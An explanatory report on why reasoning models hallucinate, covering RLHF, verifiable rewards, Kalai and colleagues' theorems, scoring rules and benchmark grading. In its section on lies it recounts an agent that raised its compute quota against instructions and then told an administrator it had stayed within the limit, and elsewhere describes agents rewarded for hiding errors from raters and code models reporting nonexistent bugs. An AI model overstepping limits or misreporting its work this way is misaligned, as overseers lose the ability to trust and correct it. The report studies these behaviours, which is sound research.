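# Why reasoning models still hallucinate: rewards for human approval and rewards for truth

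## How reasoning models are trained and what counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can solve competition mathematics and hard programming problems, but they still hallucinate. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Without searching the web, the model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. Kalai, the paper's first author, had written "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The title, university and year that the model gave were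 all plausible but wrong.

One possible explanation for such answers is the rewards used in training, the numerical scores that make some answers more likely and others less likely. To judge this explanation, we need to know which rewards are used at each stage and what each one measures.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its method. The text doesn't label sentences as true or false, and pretraining alone produces errors for statistical reasons.

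A pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version September 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, old news items and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

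Supervised fine-tuning is a large part of how developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. They train the model on example questions with good answers. It still predicts the next word, but training scores only its predictions of the words in the answer. The model learns largely the form of a reply from these examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example answer with a judgement. People see two answers to one prompt and choose the better. Since nobody can judge every answer that a model produces in training, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a single score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

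P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The reward model is trained to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose, so an answer's truth affects the loss only to the extent that it influenced that choice.

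The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a stand-in for what people want, however, and a model pushed hard enough towards a stand-in will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the model for drifting. In the version that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out, training maximises

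average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty preserves fluency and knowledge. It also makes it costlier to unlearn a habit of invention, if the starting model had one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use this same objective with a different scorer. The version in *DéjàQ* (2026) keeps the penalty but has a reward of 0 or 1. A program sets the reward by checking the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way of training large reasoning models after pretraining.

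The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers, scored them, subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how much any one update can count. Because each answer is compared with the group's average, GRPO doesn't need a separate network to estimate how good an answer is. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* tries to fix this weakness.

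The method works very well on the tasks used for grading. DeepSeek first applied it directly to the pretrained model, with no fine-tuning on examples. The training used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

R1's own training mixed more methods. It began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by GRPO on problems with checkable answers and a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used scores from preference models only in the final 400, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality does not. *Reinforcement Learning for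 LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains this order as a way to protect reasoning skills while they are still fragile. Rule-based rewards strengthen them first, and preference scores can then be used safely. R1's helpfulness score was based on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek's earlier model V3 rather than by human raters. V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts.

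The invented dissertation came from a model that had passed through every stage described here, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which stage caused the error. The cause is harder to identify in newer models. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train separate specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge them into one model. Other developers disclose less. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but its section on training does not name the rewards.

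### Approval, matching answers and truth

An approval reward depends on whether a person, or a model that predicts human judgments, likes the answer. An answer-match reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known correct one. A truth-based reward is meant to score the accuracy of the claims in an answer or of the confidence the model states in them. RLHF uses approval rewards, and standard RLVR uses answer-match rewards.

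The dissertation question shows how much these rewards can differ. Under an approval reward, R1's reply does badly with a rater who looks up the title and may do quite well with one who doesn't. Under an answer-match reward whose key contains only the true title, R1's reply and "I don't know" both get 0, while the true title followed by the false details "Harvard, 2005" gets 1. A truth-based reward would deduct for each false detail, or would score "I don't know" above R1's invented answer. This works only if the person or system checking the claims judges them correctly, which is a lot to assume.

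An answer-match reward gives credit only for correct answers, but it differs from a truth-based reward in two ways. It requires an answer key, which most questions people ask a chatbot don't have; DeepSeek used its rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic. It also gives no credit for abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under any such right-or-wrong grading, abstention is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. In the GRPO example above, an honest "I don't know" among the sixteen answers would get the same −0.6 as a made-up answer stated confidently.

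The third gap matters most for long answers. DeepSeek says R1-Zero's reward was "solely based on the correctness of final predictions", with no constraint on the reasoning. GRPO applies one number to the whole of each sampled output, so training makes a false remark in the middle of a successful solution more probable, along with the rest of the solution. Lambert notes the same problem in outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, because their training labels don't record errors in the reasoning.

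RLVR doesn't necessarily teach models to make things up, because leaving a false statement ungraded doesn't reward it. In mathematics, a false step usually spoils the result, so checking the result also discourages false steps. This stops working when the answer doesn't depend on the statement, or when the question is unlike those the model trained on. The overall effect on hallucination is disputed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports one study in which fine-tuning followed by RLVR reduced hallucination and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it, even after fine-tuning.

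### What the word covers

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and this affects the hallucination rates they report. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering would call it true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose requiring researchers to specify the "reference world" against which a claim counts as false, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

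To examine whether rewards favor truth, this report checks a model's claims against the real world and treats a summary's departure from its source as a separate failure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful to the article and false. But a summary that adds a true claim the article doesn't support is unfaithful without being false, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, so rewarding a model for sticking to its source doesn't necessarily reward it for truth.

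A reasoning slip is a faulty step in working something out, such as a dropped minus sign or a miscounted letter. Redoing the work can reveal a slip, but reasoning alone can't reveal a fact such as where Kalai earned a doctorate. The line between slips and hallucinations is not sharp. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, got 2 or 3 in ten trials, and count this as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt. R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and got the answer right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also applies the term "hallucination" to answers in which every statement is true but the reasoning behind them is flawed. Under the definition used here, those are slips but not hallucinations, because they contain no false statements.

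A false statement is a lie only if the speaker has grounds to believe the opposite. The OpenAI system card describes a fairly clear case from tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI systems. An agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500, ran its job, and told an administrator who asked about the usage that it had stayed within the original limit. The record of its own actions contradicted this. No such record exists for the dissertation, and it is unknown whether R1 had the true title stored in its parameters. Fabrication is the narrower term for invented actions, sources and tool results, which may or may not be lies.

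Liu and colleagues also restrict "hallucination" to errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude cases in which a model may register its uncertainty but has learned to sound sure anyway. This restriction is hard to reconcile with their own formal definition, which counts any visible claim that is false in the reference world, whatever its cause. It would also settle much of this report's question by definition, because overconfidence learned from rewards could never count as a cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a plausible falsehood from any cause, which leaves the question open to evidence.

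### Counting hallucinations

Most popular benchmarks grade each reply as right or wrong, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into right, wrong and abstained. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Some sources calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions. Others divide by only the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

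| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate, out of all questions | 15% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate, out of questions not answered correctly | 75% (15 of 20) | 50% (30 of 60) |

X hallucinates on half as many of these hundred questions as Y, but on a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. X answers more questions correctly, so a user who asks all hundred will get fewer false answers from it, but Y abstains on a larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly. The hallucination rate among questions not answered correctly is often more useful for studying the effect of rewards, because it depends less directly on a model's knowledge, though it becomes erratic when a model misses very few questions.

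Accuracy alone can hide an increase in wrong answers. Suppose Y stops abstaining, guesses on the 30 questions it had left unanswered, and gets 3 right. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, so its average answer-match reward also rises, even though its wrong answers increase from 30 to 57.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If Y gave 40 of its original 70 answers with 70% confidence and got 28 right, and gave the other 30 with 40% confidence and got 12 right, it would be perfectly calibrated but still wrong 30 times. If X claimed 99% confidence for each of its 95 answers, it would be overconfident, since about 84% of them were right. Whether Y's 30 wrong answers count as hallucinations should depend on what the user saw. The answer "probably 1998, though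 I'm not sure" does not present 1998 as a fact, even if a grader with an answer key marks it wrong.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can prove which behaviour a reward makes optimal, but not that training will get a real model to behave that way. With GRPO, for example, a model may fall short because it learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers fail. Experiments on human raters test a premise of the case against approval rewards, that people prefer a convincing falsehood to a less appealing truth. They don't measure how much of that preference a model learns.

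The best evidence about causes comes from controlled experiments in which researchers train copies of one starting model with different rewards and compare the results. These experiments usually involve much smaller models than the leading ones, and shorter training runs. Measurements of released models can show how often the systems people use hallucinate on a given test. But two released models tend to differ in size, data and several rewards at once, so a difference in their hallucination rates rarely has a single explanation.

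Transcripts can show a model contradicting its own record, as in the case of the computing credits, but even a striking transcript doesn't show how often this happens. Measurements of a model's internal activity can suggest whether it represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. Trials of remedies come closest to practice. If a new reward lowers the hallucination rate, then rewards can affect it, but this doesn't show that the old reward caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. These trials also need to measure accuracy and abstention, because a model that answers "I don't know" to all hundred questions has a hallucination rate of zero by either count.

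## Theory: why a model trained to predict text invents facts

Pretraining can leave a language model with a tendency to invent facts even if every sentence it learned from was true. Kalai and colleagues proved this in the paper that reported the invented dissertation, posted in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. If their account is right, the tendency begins before a model is rewarded for its answers, though rewards may preserve it or make it worse.

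### Writing a statement and judging one

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with judging them. They define a test, the "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which plausible statements each have to be marked valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, the large body of text that the training data are sampled from, and they assume that all of this text is valid. The other half are errors picked at random.

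A language model can take the test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, mark a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The theorem links the model's score on this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that it marks wrongly. |V| is the number of valid answers. For question answering, Theorem 1 divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this correction is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration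 as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues split the statements at the threshold. The model wrongly marks every error above the threshold as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so these errors add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

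Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements marked invalid. Half the test is valid text, so the share of the training distribution below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

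If a person's birthday was missing from the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, so its misclassification rate is 50%. If the training distribution always gives a date for this person, δ is zero, and by the theorem the error rate is at least 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

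Pretraining tends to make δ small. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. Suppose we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change has not reached a minimum. There is less evidence from real models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated, but it only had to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D.

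### Facts that appear once

The theorem matters most where true and false statements look alike. A model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns it can learn, but birthdays have no such patterns. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already found a way to estimate the minimum error rate from the training data alone, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

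Alan Turing devised the method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. If we shuffle the statements, the last one has a 200 in 1,000 chance of concerning someone who appears in none of the others. A new statement of the same kind therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who isn't in the training data.

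The share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, with an answer other than "I don't know", is the singleton rate. For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. The term in N is large for small collections: about 12 percentage points at a million examples, but only half a point at a billion. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a pretrained model should get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Those are 19% of the questions as they occur in the training distribution, where famous people come up more often than obscure ones.

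The errors fall on people who don't appear in the training data at all. A model could memorize everyone who appears once, and the number of these singletons only indicates how many absent people to expect. Training can't depend on answers the model never saw, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, it can then do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorizes everything it sees and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible dates, abstaining as often as the training distribution does. Its error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised by much.

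Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model writes should be false. Their bound didn't cover prompts or abstention, which the later paper added.

Both versions make a strong assumption. As *Innovation* (2026) describes it in restating the earlier framework, a model cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones outside the text it has seen. This is roughly right for birthdays, but a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, and a list of their publications gives a clue to the subject of their dissertation. With such clues, a model can do better than the singleton rate implies.

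### Facts that appear many times

The capitals of countries are as arbitrary as birthdays, but they appear repeatedly in training text. Hardly any appear only once, so the bound is close to zero, and the statistics of pretraining don't cause a model to get them wrong.

Invented references are harder to explain. As Kalai and Vempala point out, authors and publishers advertise their work, and even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university's pages and in several indexes, so few titles should be singletons. The title of Kalai's dissertation probably isn't one either, so the singleton bound doesn't account for DeepSeek-R1's invented title. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because even a model with far more parameters than there are articles has to store much besides their titles.

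The later paper covers such cases under "poor models". If even the best classifier that a type of model can provide often fails the Is-It-Valid test, every model of that type must generate errors. The paper's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it is equally likely to continue with "her mind" in both cases, and the same is true of "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

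DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example of an error caused by a poor model. The model receives the word in chunks, D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. R1 overcame this by spelling the word out. Reasoning can therefore make up for a poor model when the answer can be worked out from the question, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. The theorem applies to reasoning models too.

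Some errors have simpler causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, though the theorem assumes that text contains none. They also fail on questions unlike any they have seen. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare enough in training text to mislead some models.

### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, and trained them on 10,000 samples of film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A false share well below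 the singleton rate is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

If calibration forces errors, making a model less calibrated might reduce them. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples to make the models overconfident about them. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in T5-Small by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

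These results support the link between singletons and errors, but they offer less hope of a remedy than one might expect from the 40%. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote unprompted. A model can improve on that measure by sticking to facts it has learned well, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. When the researchers asked T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about where it was before the repetition, whereas accuracy kept rising slowly with ordinary training. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala's, so the paper isn't a fully independent check on their theory.

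### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue without relying on calibration that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a function that gives one correct output for each input, and count any departure from it as a hallucination. They number the models in some class and all possible inputs, then define the true answer to input 1 as an output other than model 1's, the true answer to input 2 as an output other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. If the true answer to each input must also differ from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

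That conclusion doesn't follow. This proof constructs a "truth" to contradict the models, and nothing connects that truth with birthdays, court cases or anything else people ask about. Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare in practice. For example, they could all be on questions more than a billion words long, which nobody asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes, even though infinitely many errors remain. This result assumes some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

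"Enough" data may be more than anyone can collect. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data are a fair sample, and the errors in their result arise because the sample is finite. They add that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. Suzuki and colleagues set the result aside as a case in which the training data and the real world follow different distributions, but this conflicts with the fair-sample assumption.

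A model can also avoid error by not answering. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that one that answers any unseen question will be wrong "in some formal world", which may not be the real one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) rules out this way of avoiding error by treating silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Not answering may well be a failure, but it isn't a false statement presented as fact, so these theorems don't show that hallucination in that sense is inevitable.

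### What later training can change

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, those that have only been pretrained. Even for these models, the result depends on calibration. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimize the pretraining loss, so it can make the miscalibration δ large, and the GPT-4 plots show worse calibration after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and Vempala interpret this change as a tradeoff in which the model loses calibration but hallucinates less.

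Losing calibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, however. In the birthday example, a model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong and a model that always gives the same wrong date is wrong every time, yet both have a δ of 1. Later training could push a model towards either behaviour, and we can't predict which from the theorem. Kalai and colleagues explain why models keep guessing by pointing to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

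## Theory: which rewards make guessing pay

Suppose a user asks what year an obscure scientist earned a doctorate, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. The scoring rule determines whether the model scores higher on average by guessing or by saying "I don't know". The same arithmetic applies to training rewards and to the tests developers use to compare models. In the formulas below, p is the chance that the guess is right.

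### One question under four rules

Under an approval reward, a rater reads the answer and gives it 1 point or none. Suppose the rater approves every right answer, spots a wrong one with probability d, and approves the wrong answers that slip through. A guess then earns nothing only if it is wrong and the rater notices, so its expected score is

1 − (1 − p) × d

With d = 0.3, the guess earns 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76, so abstaining earns more only if raters approve "I don't know" more than 76% of the time. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.7 on average, so the model gains only 0.3 by knowing the year instead of inventing it. These numbers are illustrative. Real values of d vary with the rater, the subject and the time available, and raters in RLHF usually compare two answers instead of approving one.

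In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. Their raters see only part of what a system did, form a belief about the rest, and tend to choose the behaviour they believe is better. If developers treat those choices as though the raters had seen everything, the policy that scores highest under RLHF is the one whose behaviour looks best to the raters, even with unlimited comparisons. In one example, an agent tries to install graphics software and the installation fails. If raters take a log without error messages as a sign of success, the agent gets more reward by hiding the error than by showing it. A rater who can't look up a doctorate is in a similar position. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves, because they would then know how often a log without error messages comes from a failed installation, but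 Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

An answer-match reward is simpler. The guess earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its expected score is 0.2, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing still scores higher when p is lower. For example, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to prove that abstaining is never the best response to right-or-wrong grading. If one of the possible answers must be right, at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

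An error penalty changes the order. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

This threshold goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to decide. With L = 3, the threshold is 75%, and our guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is much better. A chosen threshold t requires a penalty of L = t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. If a model knows its true chance of being right and follows the rule exactly, at least a share t of the answers it gives will be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as idealized behaviour, "not an empirical guarantee".

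A different truth-based reward keeps the guess but scores the confidence attached to it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and a wrong one earns −0.2² = −0.04. The expected score for any stated confidence is

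2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. It is then p², or 0.04 for our question. Claiming certainty would earn −0.6 on average, and abstaining would earn 0 if we treat it as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. The best response is therefore to give the guess and say that it has a 20% chance of being right.

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of confidence, lacks this property. With it, an honest 20% guess would earn about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action* that squared error has the property only when combined with the point for correctness. Without that point, the same guess would earn −0.16,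 and the model could again do better with a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

| Rule | Guess | "I don't know" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, d = 0.3 | 0.76 | The share of raters who approve it | Guess, unless that share is above 0.76 |
| Answer-match | 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| Error penalty, L = 3 | −2.2 | 0 | Abstain |
| Correctness minus squared error of confidence | 0.04 at 20% confidence, −0.6 at 100% | 0 | Guess, at 20% confidence |

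### Where approval and answer-matching fail

An approval reward works poorly when raters miss errors. If the rater catches every error, d is 1 and the guess earns 0.2, the same as under answer-matching. "I don't know" then earns more on average if raters approve it more than a fifth of the time, so with careful raters an approval reward can favour honesty where an answer-match reward can't. If the rater catches no errors, every answer earns 1, whether or not it is true. The effect of an approval reward therefore depends largely on what raters notice and how they treat "I don't know", which experiments can measure.

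Answer-matching doesn't have this weakness, because checking against the key catches every wrong final answer. It fails when the model doesn't know the answer. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each question gives one false answer in twenty if it always guesses, and few users would want it to abstain instead. At 20%, always guessing gives four false answers for every true one, yet it still earns the most reward. Developers mostly use this reward for mathematics and code, where models in training solve many of the problems. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether a habit of guessing learned there carries over to questions about people and books.

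Neither reward deals well with side claims. As in the dissertation example, an answer-match reward gives full credit to a right answer with false details attached. A rater with d = 0.3 for such details misses a false one 70% of the time, and may prefer the answer because it is more specific. The error penalty and the confidence score defined above also grade only the final answer, so discouraging false details requires a reward that checks them.

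### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Most tests that developers use to compare models follow the answer-match rule. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale and may give partial credit for abstaining. Judging by its rubric, though, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations.

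Four of the ten benchmarks, including WildBench, use language models as graders, which, like human raters, sometimes reward wrong answers. If a grader accepted 5% of wrong answers, the expected score of our guess would rise from 0.2 to 0.24.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same lack of credit in four other well-known benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It also notes that the benefit of guessing depends on the type of question. Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options but almost nothing on a test that asks for a working program, where guessing helps only if the guess is partly informed.

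The count of nine in ten slightly overstates the problem. IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions, such as a required format, and "I don't know" seems rarely, if ever, the right reply. In SWE-bench, models repair software, and a failed attempt that the tests catch does less harm than a false statement that a user believes. The case is strongest for benchmarks that test factual knowledge or expert judgement, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

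A benchmark score is not normally a training reward, and taking a test doesn't change a model's parameters. The influence runs through the developers. They try different data, training methods and versions of a model, and they tend to keep whatever scores best. If the score is accuracy, repeated selection can favour models that guess, even when no single training reward did. Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of the paper that this is one reason hallucinations persist, and they give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

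| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Average score with a penalty of 1, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini would lead a leaderboard based on accuracy by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The last row, added to OpenAI's figures, subtracts 1 for each error, which reverses the order. A model that never answers would score 0 and rank above both, so a penalised score works best alongside accuracy.

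The example shows that accuracy can rank models in the wrong order for anyone who cares about errors, but not that such rankings made models guess. OpenAI asserts that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. As a leading developer, it is well placed to know, but its post doesn't measure the effect. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy, which counts against a strong version of the claim. A direct test would have one developer select some models by accuracy and others by a score that penalises errors, then compare how often the two groups guess.

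### Does training find the best response?

Training changes a model in small steps from its starting behaviour, using the answers the model happens to sample, so it may not reach the behaviour with the highest expected score.

Suppose a model trained with an answer-match reward is asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it samples 16 random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is about 4%. In the other 96% of cases every answer scores 0, and the question gives GRPO no training signal. When each guess has a probability p = 0.2 of being right, about 97% of groups contain a right answer, and training makes that answer more likely at the expense of any "I don't know" in the group. An answer-match reward therefore encourages guessing most on questions where guesses sometimes succeed. If a model confidently invents birthdays after such training, the behaviour probably came from earlier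 stages or spread from questions where guessing worked.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well expected scores predict the result of training. In one task, a small model had to say whether a Python function was correct. Calling it correct earned b points, whether or not that was true. Calling it buggy earned r points only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest answer earns p × r on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Training should therefore preserve honest answers when p × r is greater than b.

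That comparison was largely right. Across seven set-ups involving logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed in a run where the honest answer had the higher expected score at the start. The exceptions were runs where its expected score started slightly lower than that of bluffing. In one set of logic puzzles it started 5% lower, yet all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest, because the model got better at producing valid evidence before bluffing took over. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran four controls that rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all four, because getting better at producing evidence did not raise its expected reward.

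A higher reward for the honest answer didn't always stop models from bluffing. Two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, even though the honest answer's expected score was three times the bluff's. The reward for finding bugs had made them report bugs that weren't there.

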